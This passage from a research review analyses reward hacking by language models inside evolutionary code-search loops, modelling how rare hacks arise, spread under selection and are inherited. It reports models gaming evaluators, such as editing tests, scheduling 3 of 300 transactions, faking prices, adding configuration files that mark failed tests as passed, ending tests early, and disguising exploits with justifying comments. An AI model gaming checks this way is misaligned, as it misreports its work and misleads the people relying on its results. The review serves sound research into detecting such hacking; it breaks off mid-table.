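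These shares allow a rough estimate of how often each model could cheat through code alone. For Opus 4.1, the estimate is at most 21% of its 50% cheating rate, or about 11% of tasks. For GPT-5, the three methods other than editing tests make up at least 42% of the cheating, so the estimate is at least 42% of its 54% rate, or about 23% of tasks. The two models cheat at similar rates as agents but could differ by a factor of two as mutation operators. The estimate assumes that the shares apply equally to each model and its harness, and that a model doesn't turn to another method when it can't edit the tests. Opus 4.1's cheating fell markedly when the tests were read-only, which supports the direction of the estimate.

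### Scores and failed attempts

Seeing a failed test gives a model a reason to cheat and information about how to do it. In ImpossibleBench, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average cheating rate on the SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%, and the pass rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that models become more inclined to cheat after honest attempts fail. But more attempts also give a model more chances to make a hack work, so the cheating rate could have risen even if models became no more willing to cheat.

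Repeated failure has a small effect compared with the instructions, and models often hack before they have had time to fail repeatedly. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, half of the first hacks under the vague warning occurred in the first quarter of the run. An agent can find the planted folder as soon as it lists the files, so this timing may be typical only of easy shortcuts. Still, these early hacks weaken the argument that a mutation operator will behave honestly because it hasn't experienced failure.

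It is also unclear whether harder tasks cause more hacking. Roth and colleagues found more hacking on tasks that took models longer to solve, whereas in ImpossibleBench models cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks. Zhong and colleagues suggest this is because even a shortcut takes time to work out in a difficult repository. By contrast, reading a planted solution takes little effort on any task and saves the most work on hard ones. Progress in an evolutionary search usually gets harder over time, and whether this increases hacking may depend on whether the evaluator's flaw is as easy to exploit as a planted solution.

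The model can see from the scores in a loop prompt what to improve, but it doesn't see a record of repeated failures. The scores can also be too informative, and Cheng and colleagues advise users to adjust the level of detail in the feedback so that it guides the search without causing overfitting.

A mutation operator also has no formal way to give up. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end a run by flagging the task for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on SWE-bench fell from 54% to 9% and o3's fell from 49% to 12%, but the option had much less effect on Opus 4.1. A search loop generally needs a program from every call, so a reply that the score can't be improved honestly would count as a failed call. Lacking a way to give up should still matter less in a search loop than on an impossible task.

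### Does a new prompt reorder the models?

In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, the ranking of models by hack rate was almost the same with no warning as with the vague one. Only GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 swapped places, on a difference of 1.5 points, so the rank correlation across the five models was 0.9. The gaps between models changed much more. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 3 points above GLM-5.2 without a warning and 35 points above it with the vague one. Each of the three commercial models ran in its own developer's harness, so some of these differences may come from the harness.

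ImpossibleBench shows a larger interaction between model and prompt. GPT-5 and o3 cheated at similar rates under the loose prompts, but under the strict one GPT-5 cheated on 1% of problems and o3 on 33%. GPT-5's fall from 92% to 1% is a drop of about 7 in log-odds. For o3 to fall by the same amount and end at 33%, it would have had to start at about 99.8%. Rewording the prompt mattered more here than switching models, contrary to the prediction of the disposition account.

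The models' ranking by hack rate changed more when the kind of hack changed than when the warning did. Roth and colleagues also ran four of their models on ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie. All four hacked 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks and at most 2% of EvilGenie's. Of the four, GLM-5.2 hacked most often in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* and least often on ImpossibleBench. Reading a planted solution and fitting code to a bad test are evidently different behaviors. Fitting code to a bad test is closer to what a mutation operator can do, but the ImpossibleBench rates are all so high that they do little to distinguish the models.

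### Prompts varied inside a loop

No published study appears to have varied the prompt in an evolutionary loop and counted the hacks. The nearest work measures other outcomes. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) tested 50 wordings of the instruction to change a program, from a request for exploratory modifications to one for slight restructuring. For each wording, a model repeatedly changed programs of three initial sizes, which gave 150 chains of 300 steps in total. In 71% of the chains, the model produced fewer than 100 different programs. For most wordings, it returned to the same programs far more often than a classical method did when replacing parts of a program at random.

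That study shows that some habits of a mutation operator persist through many rewordings of the prompt, as the disposition account would predict. But the 50 prompts differed mainly in how much change they asked for. None of the printed examples mentions a purpose or forbids a shortcut, which are the kinds of wording that affected hacking in agents.

Cheng and colleagues studied how much information about a problem to give the model. They describe a trade-off between finding a solution quickly and leaving room to search for a better one, but don't report how the information affected the hack rate. *ThetaEvolve* (2025), which trains a model during an OpenEvolve-style search, cites evidence from AlphaEvolve that advice in the prompt can strongly affect the final result. If advice can steer a search towards better honest programs, it could plausibly also steer one away from hacks, but a higher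 final score doesn't show which happened.

According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, AlphaEvolve's developers also put known hack patterns into the prompt of a separate critique agent, which checks the user's experiment during setup. The agent caught common problems early, but reward hacks still often appeared during the search. Its warnings help the user repair the evaluator, so this doesn't show whether the same warnings would make the model that writes the proposals hack less.

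In some loops, the prompt changes during the search. *ThetaEvolve* describes how AlphaEvolve evolves the problem description and advice in a separate database, a feature OpenEvolve doesn't support. If the search keeps the instructions that lead to high scores, it could also keep wording that encourages hacks the evaluator accepts, even if the user's original prompt discouraged hacking.

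## What do many samples, selection and inherited code do to a small hack rate?

An evolutionary loop makes hundreds or thousands of proposals and builds on the ones that score well, so a hack rate too small to notice on a benchmark can determine the outcome of a search. Two models with very different hack rates can also have almost the same chance of producing a hacked result. Once a hack enters the population, its spread depends on the selection rule and on what the model does with inherited code, neither of which a benchmark hack rate measures.

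### The chance of at least one hack

Let q be the probability that a proposal contains a hack that the evaluator accepts, given that no earlier proposal in the run contained one. This is narrower than the per-proposal hack rate p, because it leaves out hacks that the model copies from a parent program. If q is the same for every proposal, the chance that N proposals in a row are all clean is (1 − q)^N, so

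P(at least one hack) = 1 − (1 − q)^N.

Suppose q is 1% for model A and 0.05% for model B. The table uses 200 proposals (a fairly short run) and 8,000 proposals (40 such runs).

| | Model A (q = 1%) | Model B (q = 0.05%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one hack in 200 proposals | 86.6% | 9.5% |
| Chance of at least one hack in 8,000 proposals | nearly 100% | 98.2% |
| Average number of proposals up to the first hack | 100 | 2,000 |
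| Expected number of separately invented hacks in 8,000 proposals | 80 | 4 |

The twentyfold difference in q shrinks to a ninefold difference in the chance of a hack after 200 proposals, and almost vanishes after 8,000. The model with the higher q always has the higher chance of a hack over the same number of proposals, because the formula rises with q. But even a benchmark that gave both models' exact rates might not help anyone choose one that would get through 8,000 proposals without a hack, because neither model would.

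The models still differ in the last two rows. Someone who reads every suspicious program has 80 invented hacks to find with model A and 4 with model B, and model B's search runs much longer before the first hack can influence it.

Benchmarks are also too small to measure rates like these. MiniMax M2.7 submitted no bypass in 100 SWE-Marathon trials, but a model with a true rate of 3% per trial would have about a one in twenty chance of the same result. With a true rate of 1%, the chance would be more than a third.

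### Some problems are easier to hack than others

The calculation so far uses the same q for every proposal. In practice q varies, and the effect depends on whether it varies within a run or between runs.

Suppose half the prompts have a q of 2% and the other half have a q of zero, so the average is still 1%. If the two kinds alternate within a run of 200 proposals, the chance of at least one hack is 86.7%, almost the same as with a constant 1%. But if each run uses only one kind of prompt, half the runs have a 98.2% chance and half have none. The average chance is then 49%, and more proposals cannot raise it above 50%.

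In a loop, parent programs and scores change from call to call, but the problem description and the evaluator stay the same for the whole run, so a good part of q is probably common to all the run's proposals. When q differs between problems in this way, the average chance of at least one hack across problems is always lower than the formula gives for the average q.

A convenient way to describe such a spread is the Beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a/(a + b). When a is below 1, most problems have a q close to zero and a few have a much higher one. Averaging (1 − q)^N over this distribution gives

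P(no hack) = Γ(a + b) · Γ(b + N) ÷ [Γ(b) · Γ(a + b + N)],

where Γ is the gamma function, a continuous version of the factorial. For large N this is close to a constant times N^(−a). The reason is that the problems still clean after N proposals are mostly those with a q below about 1/N, and their share of all problems is proportional to (1/N)^a. If a is 0.5, it takes four times as many proposals to halve the share of clean problems.

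| Model | Proposals | Chance of a hack if q is constant | Chance if q varies between problems (a = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (average q = 1%) | 200 | 86.6% | 55.5% |
| B (average q = 0.05%) | 200 | 9.5% | 8.7% |
| A | 8,000 | nearly 100% | 92.2% |
| B | 8,000 | 98.2% | 66.7% |

After 8,000 proposals, a third of the problems now remain clean with model B, compared with about 8% with model A. This means the difference between models shrinks much less over long runs if some problems are very hard to hack. This is less reassuring for a user with one particular problem, because that problem may be easy to hack.

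There is good evidence for spreads of this kind in other tasks, but not in hacking. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied models' repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems, and repeated attempts to get models to answer 159 harmful requests. For each problem or request, the chance that all N attempts had failed fell exponentially, as (1 − q)^N does. Averaged over all problems or requests, that chance usually fell much more slowly, as a power of N. They proved that this happens only if enough problems have a success rate near zero. Llama 3 8B was an exception, because every harmful request eventually worked on it and its average fell faster than any power law.

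Reward hacks could follow either pattern. An evaluator that checks its inputs and outputs thoroughly may have no flaw that the model can exploit. The problem's q would then be zero, a case the Beta distribution does not include.

### Forecasting a long run from a short one

If q is too small to measure directly, it may still be possible to estimate it by extrapolation. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* for behaviors such as giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals. For each of several hundred prompts, they estimated the probability that the model would produce the behavior. They then took the ten highest probabilities, transformed them so that they should lie on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts, and extended the line to a much larger number of prompts.

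Using a sample of 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000 gave results within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of the forecasts for harmful instructions. Other forecasts, made from 1,000 prompts, estimated the chance that at least one response in a large set would contain a particular harmful answer. Their average error was 1.3 on a base-ten logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 20. This average error is as large as the difference between models A and B.

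The method also requires the small and large sets of prompts to come from the same distribution. Agentic benchmarks and evolutionary loops use very different prompts, so a benchmark result is not a valid starting point. A short pilot run of the same loop would be better, but even there the prompts change as the search proceeds, because selection determines which programs they contain.

Other work on rare behaviors suggests this requirement matters. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated probabilities of about one in 10,000 for single prompts and found that the estimates could show how sensitive a model is to input changes. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) measured how likely 12 models were to consume excessive resources. The estimates varied substantially with the prompt distribution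 as well as the model.

### How one hack takes over a population

Once a hack exists, selection can multiply it, and a simple model shows how fast. Suppose a loop holds 40 programs and replaces them all in each round. To fill each place, it picks two programs at random and asks the language model for a changed version of the one with the higher score. This is called a two-way tournament. Assume also that a hacked program outscores every honest one, that its child keeps the hack with probability r, and that no new hacks appear.

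If x is the share of hacked programs, a parent is honest only when both picks are honest, which has probability (1 − x)². The expected share in the next round is therefore

x′ = r · [1 − (1 − x)²] = r · (2x − x²).

If children always keep the hack, r is 1 and each round squares the honest share. With one hack among 40 programs, the honest share starts at 97.5% and falls to 95.1%, 90.4%, 81.7%, 66.7%, 44.5% and 19.8%. After six rounds, or 240 proposals, the hack is in 80% of the population.

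If children sometimes lose the hack, the outcome depends on r. While the hack is rare, x² is negligible and x′ is about 2r · x, so the hack spreads only if r is above one half. Above that threshold, it settles at a share of 2 − 1/r, which is 33% for an r of 0.6 and 75% for an r of 0.8. Stronger selection lowers the threshold. In tournaments between s programs, a rare hack spreads if r exceeds 1/s, so in four-way tournaments it spreads if more than a quarter of a hacked program's children keep it.

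These are expected values, and luck matters a lot while there is only one hacked program. In the first round, there is a 13% chance that none of the 40 tournaments picks it. Over all rounds, a hack with an r of 1 dies out about one time in five.

Several of the assumptions don't hold in real loops. AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve keep old programs in a database, so a hacked program can keep the top score and become the final result even if all its children lose the hack. Sorting programs into cells, separating them on islands or rejecting near-copies slows the spread. The threshold of one half is specific to the two-way tournament. In general, a hack spreads when each hacked program leads, on average, to more than one hacked program after it.

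In Vesper, Ishibashi and colleagues have a second agent inspect each candidate that passes evaluation, and exclude the ones it flags from the pool of possible parents. By the condition above, catching just over half of the hacked children in a two-way tournament would stop a rare hack from spreading, even with an r of 1. This assumes that the agent's misses are independent, but copies of one exploit look alike, and an agent that accepts the first will probably accept the rest.

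### Six hundred logged searches

IBM researchers recorded a takeover of this kind. For *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) replayed the logs of 600 searches in which GPT-5-mini wrote the proposals. The searches used three methods (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve) on five problems. Each combination of method and problem had 40 runs of 200 proposals, for a total of 8,000 proposals per combination.

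Oved and colleagues mainly studied how many tokens evolutionary search uses. A proposal in a search used about six times as many tokens as a program the model wrote from the task description alone, because the search prompts also contain earlier programs. When they gave both approaches the same number of tokens and removed hacked programs, evolution won by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations. Removing the hacks mattered most in transaction scheduling, where a program arranges 300 database transactions to maximise throughput. AdaEvolve's best program there scored 5.06 times as high as the best independently written one, but it scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. Without such programs, the ratio fell to 1.02.

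The scorer did not check that every transaction was in the schedule. In the run where the exploit spread furthest, the 69 highest-scoring programs all contained it, and over a third of all candidates had the score the exploit produced.

Cloudcast, the problem of copying data cheaply between cloud regions, had a less obvious flaw. Its simulator calculated the price of a plan from the network data that the program submitted, not from the original network. A plan could therefore deliver all the data and still be priced at a fraction of its true cost. Running the program again gave the same false price, so Oved and colleagues could find these hacks only by comparing the submitted network with the original.

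| Problem | What the scorer accepted | Runs whose best program failed the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | 3 of 300 transactions scheduled | 3 of 120 |
| Cloudcast | No data sent | 2 of 113 |
| Cloudcast | False prices | 2 of 113 |
| Prism (placing models on GPUs) | 2% of requests served | 22 of 120 |
| Circle packing | No invalid programs | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn triangle (spreading points in a triangle) | No invalid programs | 0 of 120 |

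The share of runs with a hacked winner ranges from zero to 18% across problems, even though all the results come from one model and the same three search methods. The evaluators for the two geometry problems validate the output themselves. The range supports the idea that q differs greatly between problems, but only Prism's rate is clearly different from the others, since a difference between 3 and 0 runs out of 120 could be chance.

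The transaction results can also be used to roughly separate inventing the exploit from copying it. A run that found the exploit would almost certainly have ended with it, because it scored far above any legitimate program, so about 2.5% of the runs found it. If q is the chance that a single proposal invents the exploit, solving 1 − (1 − q)^200 = 0.025 gives about 0.013%, or one proposal in 7,900. But the 69 programs from the worst run alone make up 0.29% of the 24,000 proposals on this problem, more than 20 times that rate. A hack rate based on counting hacked proposals would therefore mostly measure how the exploit spread.

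Taking the best result of many runs has a similar effect. Only one transaction run in 40 ended with an exploit, but the best program of all 40 runs was an exploit for two of the three methods.

Hacked winners are too few to compare models, even after searches of this size. Oved and colleagues repeated the three systems problems with Gemini 2.5 Flash and found no exploit among 118 transaction winners, against 3 of 120 for GPT-5-mini. If the two models were equally prone to this hack, all three cases would still come from the same model about a quarter of the time. On Cloudcast, Gemini had more winners with false prices, three against two for GPT-5-mini.

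### Does a model keep the hack it inherits?

The spread of a hack depends on r, the chance that a child program keeps it. A model can affect r by copying, repairing or extending the code it inherits. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a single agent's hack as lasting only as long as the agent, but an exploit in an evolving design as passing to every descendant, which amounts to assuming that r is 1.

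This may be close to the truth for loops that use diffs. The harness copies every line that the model doesn't replace, so a hack survives unless the model happens to edit that passage or decides to repair it. Changes to numerical constants are the most common type of edit, so most children probably keep their parent's logic. A whole-file rewrite gives the model more opportunity to drop the hack.

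The hack also doesn't have to survive for long. Pelleriti and colleagues traced each run's best program back to the initial one and found that the chain was typically only four to six programs deep. A hack survives five edits 59% of the time if r is 0.9 and 3% of the time if r is 0.5. A deleted hack could also come back, since about 30% of the lines that models added during those searches were exact copies of lines that an earlier edit had deleted.

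Similar hacks in one population can arise independently. In *Harmony Harness* (2026), a search evolved the software around a security-repair agent, and child programs repeatedly hard-coded the kinds of crash that occurred in the tasks used for scoring. One child treated every bug as an out-of-bounds read, while another included a series of fixes for out-of-bounds writes. These look more like separate inventions under the same pressure than one inherited trick. Telling the two apart requires comparing each program with its parent.

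### An experiment on copied hacks

The best measurements of copying come from coding agents that share their work. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) first trained small open-weight models to hack. They trained the models on synthetic documents describing ways to cheat a Python testing program, then used reinforcement learning with an evaluator that those methods could fool. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model learned mainly to add a configuration file that makes failed tests count as passed, while a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model learned mainly to end the test process early and report success.

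These two models were the sources. In the basic experiment, a target model without this training attempted 163 hard programming-contest problems. Before each problem, it saw 3, 5 or 10 of a source's solutions to other problems, with a note that each had passed the automatic grader. It then wrote one answer, without feedback. Hu and colleagues counted the answer as a hack if it contained one of the known methods, passed the weak evaluator and failed a strict one. They checked 400 of these cases by hand and agreed with the classification in all of them.

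The table gives the share of answers that were hacks for 8 of the 14 target models.

| Target model | Configuration file, 3 examples | Configuration file, 10 examples | Early exit, 3 examples | Early exit, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% | 18.0% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.8% | 76.7% | 2.5% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% | 21.4% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 40.9% | 8.8% | 15.6% |
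| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% | 8.0% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 11.0% | 16.4% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

The other six models stayed at or below about 1%. When the sources had received only the documents or only the reinforcement learning, no target exceeded about 2%, so the high rates come from the hacked examples rather than the problems.

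GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are at opposite ends both here and on SWE-Marathon, but their positions are reversed. GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26% of its SWE-Marathon trials and Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. With hacked examples in the prompt, Opus 4.7 copied the configuration file in up to 85% of its answers and GPT-5.5 in less than 1%. The two Gemini models have high rates in both. Four shared models are too few for a meaningful correlation, but this pair shows that a low rate of inventing hacks doesn't guarantee a low rate of copying them.

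The form of the hack matters too. Hu and colleagues point out that a configuration file looks like a reusable part of the test set-up, whereas a command to end the program has no visible connection to the problem. Opus 4.7 may therefore have mistaken the file for something the team's solutions needed. In a loop, that mistake would raise r just as deliberate cheating would.

GPT-5.5's low rate also depends on getting only one attempt. In another version, a target whose first answer failed could revise it for up to eight rounds after seeing the test errors. With ten examples from the Qwen source, GPT-5.5 hacked in 25% of these cases. A mutation operator gets no such conversation, so the single-attempt figure is more relevant to it.

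### When models extend a hack

Hu and colleagues also removed the original source and ran a six-step chain, in which each agent saw passing solutions from the previous agent and wrote its own. On the full set of problems, honest solutions generally diluted the hacks. When they used only problems that the target model solved honestly in at most half of its attempts, the hacks persisted in several chains.

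In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents that started from the early-exit hack, the hack became more common and changed. Later agents placed the exit command inside otherwise normal code and added comments to justify it, which a judge model rated as more persuasive further along the chain. When given ten examples from the end of one such chain, Qwen3-235B hacked in 87% of its answers, compared with 16% when the examples came from the original Gemma model. Selection in these chains was only pass or fail. A loop that keeps whatever its evaluator accepts could likewise favor versions of a hack that later model calls are more likely to keep.

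Hu and colleagues derive a threshold that resembles the one for tournaments. Suppose each agent sees k examples. Let θ be the chance that it produces a hack when exactly one example contains one, and let u be its chance of passing without a hack when none does. Assuming that agents never hack without a hacked example, a rare hack grows along the chain if

R = k · θ ÷ u

is greater than 1. With five examples, a θ of 10% and a u of 80%, R is about 0.6 and the hack dies out. If the problems are harder and u falls to 25%, R is 2 and the hack spreads, although the model copies no more readily than before. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems, R was about 3.4 when the hacked examples contained justifications, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 6.3, and below 1 when they didn't.

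Adding honest solutions to the shared examples reversed the hack's growth when they made up about half or more of the candidates, as the formula predicted. Honest programs give less protection in an evolutionary loop if the hack outscores them, because selection then favors the hack however many honest programs there are.

One further experiment is closer to a loop because the model's prompt contains several programs for the same problem. An agent received one hacked solution and three others, with a note of which had passed, and wrote the final version. If at least one clean agent's solution had passed, the final version was almost never a hack. If none had, hacks often survived, most often with Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This suggests that models repair or avoid a hack when they have a legitimate program that works equally well. But in a loop with a flawed evaluator, the legitimate programs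 in the prompt would usually have visibly lower scores.

The rates in the table are therefore not estimates of r. The targets wrote new code for a new problem, so the hack appeared only if they reproduced it. A mutation operator that returns a diff keeps the parent's hack unless the diff removes it, so the rates probably underestimate inheritance. But the examples came from sources trained to cheat in a particular way, and a hack such as a missing line may be easier or harder to notice than an added file. No published study appears to have given models hacked parent programs in an evolutionary loop and counted how many children kept the hack.

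### Why agentic benchmarks don't measure inheritance

An agentic benchmark normally starts every run from code that contains no exploits. In *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), agents typically began with an honest attempt and searched the repository's history for the solution only after that attempt stalled. Such a run shows whether a model will find or invent a shortcut, but not whether it would leave an earlier exploit in place when that exploit already had a high score.

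Benchmarks with planted shortcuts don't fill this gap. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, the agent has to take a deliberate step to use the folder with the reference solution. When inherited code already contains a hack, the model can keep the benefit by leaving the hack in place. Hu and colleagues likewise warn that testing agents separately with clean prompts can miss failures that arise when they build on one another's work.

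The omission matters more in longer searches. As N grows, almost any model will produce a hack if the evaluator has a flaw the model can exploit, so the differences in q that a benchmark might predict become less important. The hack's share of the population then depends on r and the selection rule. Many loops also mix several models, so one model may introduce a hack and another may copy it. A single proposal from a model like GPT-5.5 could introduce an exploit that a model like Opus 4.7 would rarely write but would keep in most later programs.

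## Do the models that hack most as agents also hack most inside evolutionary loops?

No published study appears to report hack rates for the same models both on an agentic benchmark and as mutation operators without tools. The nearest studies cover two or three models each, and few of those models appear in the agentic benchmarks. When the same models appear in two settings, their ranking by hack rate often changes, but there are too few such models to show whether agentic hack rates predict how models behave in evolutionary loops.

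### Coding agents as mutation operators

Ishibashi and colleagues measured hack rates for two OpenAI models in Vesper, their framework in which a coding agent acts as the mutation operator. The agents had to pack 26 circles into a unit square without overlaps and make the sum of the radii as large as possible. AlphaEvolve had reached a sum of 2.6358. Each condition had two runs of up to 40 million tokens each. In half the conditions, the agents could also query a database of earlier attempts.

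The detector, Vesper's second agent that inspects each accepted program, always ran on GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, the cheaper of the two models.

| Model writing the programs | Database of attempts | Programs per run | Share flagged as hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 568 | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 338 | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | Yes | 87 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | No | 101 | 0% |

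Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models hack more. The difference between these two models is too large to be chance, because the mini model's 376 programs would have included nearly 30 hacks if it had hacked at a rate of 7.8%. But two models from one company are too few to support a general claim about capability. The mini model may also hack occasionally, since a rate of up to about 0.8% is compatible with finding no hacks in 376 programs.

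The detector could miss hacks or flag legitimate programs. The paper reports no comparison with human judgments, and the mini model judged its own programs as well. The runs without a detector provide a partial check, because they also show a difference between the models. No circle in the square can have a radius above 0.5, so the sum of 26 radii can't exceed 13. In those runs, programs by GPT-5.2-Codex received scores above 10 billion, while the mini model's best score was a believable 2.63598.

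Flagged programs could not become parents, so most of the flagged hacks were probably new rather than copied. The 7.8% and 16.6% rates are therefore closer to q, the chance that a proposal introduces a hack, than the share of hacked programs would be in a loop without a detector. The rate may have been higher with the database because agents picked up ideas from hacks the detector had missed, but two runs per condition are too few to tell.

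### The same two models without tools

The paper also includes OpenEvolve runs with both models on the same problem and with the same token budget, where each proposal came from a single call without tools. These runs had no detector, so there are no hack rates. However, the highest recorded score was 2.54 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 2.48 for the mini model, so no program received an impossible score.

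GPT-5.2-Codex wrote about 3,000 programs in its two OpenEvolve runs, and none got an impossible score. If 0.1% of its proposals had been hacks with impossible scores, there would have been a 95% chance of seeing at least one, assuming the proposals were independent. The same model did produce impossible scores as an agent in Vesper, where it wrote fewer programs. This is the closest existing comparison of one model in both roles, and it supports the affordance account. GPT-5.2-Codex also hacks more than the mini model in Vesper, but neither produced an impossible score in OpenEvolve, so a ranking of models by how much they hack as agents can disappear inside an evolutionary loop.

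Besides giving the model tools, Vesper differs from OpenEvolve by placing the evaluation code in the repository that the agent works on and giving the agent unrestricted access to the files in its workspace. Ishibashi and colleagues don't print the code of any hack, so it is unclear whether the agents changed the evaluator or wrote programs that it scored wrongly. A model without tools could hack only in the second way. A modest hack in OpenEvolve, such as circles that overlap slightly, also wouldn't be apparent from the highest score.

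The evaluator may matter more than the models. If OpenEvolve's evaluator checked that the packing was valid here, as the one used by Oved and colleagues did, even models with very different tendencies to hack would all show zero hacks. Oved and colleagues also counted exploits by GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on other problems, but those counts can't be compared with agentic hack rates from SWE-Marathon, which tested neither model.

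### A tree search with a private score

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, listed at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, ranked three models in opposite orders on Kernel-Bench and ALE-Bench. Zhao and colleagues wrote it before SpecBench and reprinted it with that benchmark. Its tree search, which selected versions by a public score over 100 steps, resembles an evolutionary loop. The team ran each combination of model, configuration and task three times.

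Across all configurations, 73.8% of the Kernel-Bench searches and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench searches improved the public score without improving the private one. These percentages count whole searches, so they are not per-proposal hack rates. Zhao and colleagues also measured a hacking gap, the average difference between the improvements in public and private scores over the starting program. The table gives both measures for the basic configuration.

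| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel-Bench, hack rate | 84.0% ± 3.1 | 81.0% ± 0.8 | 70.5% ± 4.1 |
| Kernel-Bench, hacking gap | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| ALE-Bench, hack rate | 33.3% ± 13.1 | 43.3% ± 19.3 | 55.7% ± 5.8 |
| ALE-Bench, hacking gap | 0.83 | 2.24 | 1.84 |

The four measures rank the same three models in three different orders, so no agentic benchmark could match them all. Anyone testing whether a benchmark predicts behavior in evolutionary loops would have to choose in advance which measure it should predict.

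### Why honest work can count as a hack

On Kernel-Bench, a search counted as a hack if the kernel ran faster alone but training with it ran no faster, or if the training run failed. This definition includes edits that most people would call hacks, such as disabling the calculation of gradients, which training needs, but it can also include a good kernel. Suppose a kernel takes up 2% of training time and the model makes it twice as fast, so that training takes 99% as long as before. If the measured speed has a random error of 2%, training will appear no faster about 31% of the time, and the search will count as a hack.

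On ALE-Bench, selection alone could produce a high hack rate. Suppose a model's edits have no real effect on a heuristic's quality but randomly help on some test cases and hurt on others. After 100 steps, the search will almost certainly find a version that scores better on the few public cases. That version is about as likely to score worse as better on the private cases, so about half of such searches would count as hacks even though the model never tried to exploit anything. The study has no control of this kind, so it is impossible to say how much of the 46.8% is overfitting by chance.

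The reported growth of hacking with longer searches has a similar problem. The abstract describes a rise from 26.4% at 10 steps to 57.8% at 100. According to the full paper, these figures are the difference between two shares of Kernel-Bench tasks:

difference = share with a public improvement − share with a private improvement.

This gap equals the hack rate minus the share of tasks that improved only in private, so it can't exceed the hack rate. It would probably grow even if the model behaved the same way at every step, because a longer search has more chances to find an edit that raises only the public score. The rise is therefore good evidence that long searches are risky, but weak evidence that models become more likely to hack at each step as a search continues.

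### Asking the model to check itself

The five configurations differed in whether the model reviewed its own search. In a review, which the researchers call retrospection, the model saw the versions tried so far, with their code changes and scores, and judged whether the search was exploiting the benchmark. If it thought so, later prompts included its warning. The evaluation stayed the same. The table gives hack rates averaged over the three models.

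| When the model reviewed the search | Kernel-Bench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After each step with a probability of 10% | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After each step with a probability of 15% | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After each step with a probability of 20% | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After an improvement in the best public score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

There is no obvious reason why reviews should help at 15% but not at 10% or 20%. The simplest explanation is that hack rates vary by almost 20 points between groups of runs, even when the settings are nearly the same. The three models differ by only 13.5 points on Kernel-Bench, so their ranking there may be less certain than the stated margins of error suggest.

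Reviews after an improvement coincided with the lowest rate on Kernel-Bench and the highest on ALE-Bench. A model may recognise a kernel that skips part of its work, but it can't easily tell from code and public scores which heuristic will fail on unseen cases. If so, self-review would help mainly against deliberate exploits.

### Changing the harness but not the model

The same research group later found a large change in hacking when only the agent's code changed. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), one agent repeatedly rewrote another's code, and the system kept a rewrite if it improved results on hidden evaluations. The system kept seven of the 99 rewrites proposed during an eight-day run. All the rewritten agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash during this search.

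The team then tested some of the agents on GPU kernels, a kind of task it had not used to choose the rewrites. By the earlier study's definition, the hack rate was 55% for the initial agent, 39% for an intermediate one and 32% for the final one. With 38 combinations of kernel and training job, these rates correspond to 21, 15 and 12 hacks.

The 23-point fall is larger than the 13.5-point gap between the models in the earlier study. It is about twice its standard error if the combinations are independent, but they probably aren't, since several share a kernel. Srikanth and colleagues don't know which rewrites caused the fall. One possible cause is a new line in every code-writing prompt, which told the model that private data would decide the score and that it should prefer robust solutions. The final agent also used much shorter prompts and spread its attempts over several approaches, whereas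 the initial agent always built on the best program so far.

In SpecBench, the effect of the search method depended on the agent, so changing only the search method could change which agent looks worse. Zhao and colleagues found that Codex had its largest gap between visible and held-out test scores when the search refined a single lineage of programs and kept the best one. OpenCode, an open-source agent that they ran with several other models, had its largest gap with a tree search.

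### The orderings compared

None of the three models in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* was tested in SWE-Marathon or *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. SpecBench's Codex runs used GPT-5.2-Codex, which hacked in Vesper, but the mini model has no SpecBench result to compare it with. The table therefore relies mostly on the experiment by Hu and colleagues, in which models saw solutions containing a hack and wrote one answer to a new problem.

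| Settings compared | Order as agents, most hacking first | Order in the other setting |
|---|---|---|
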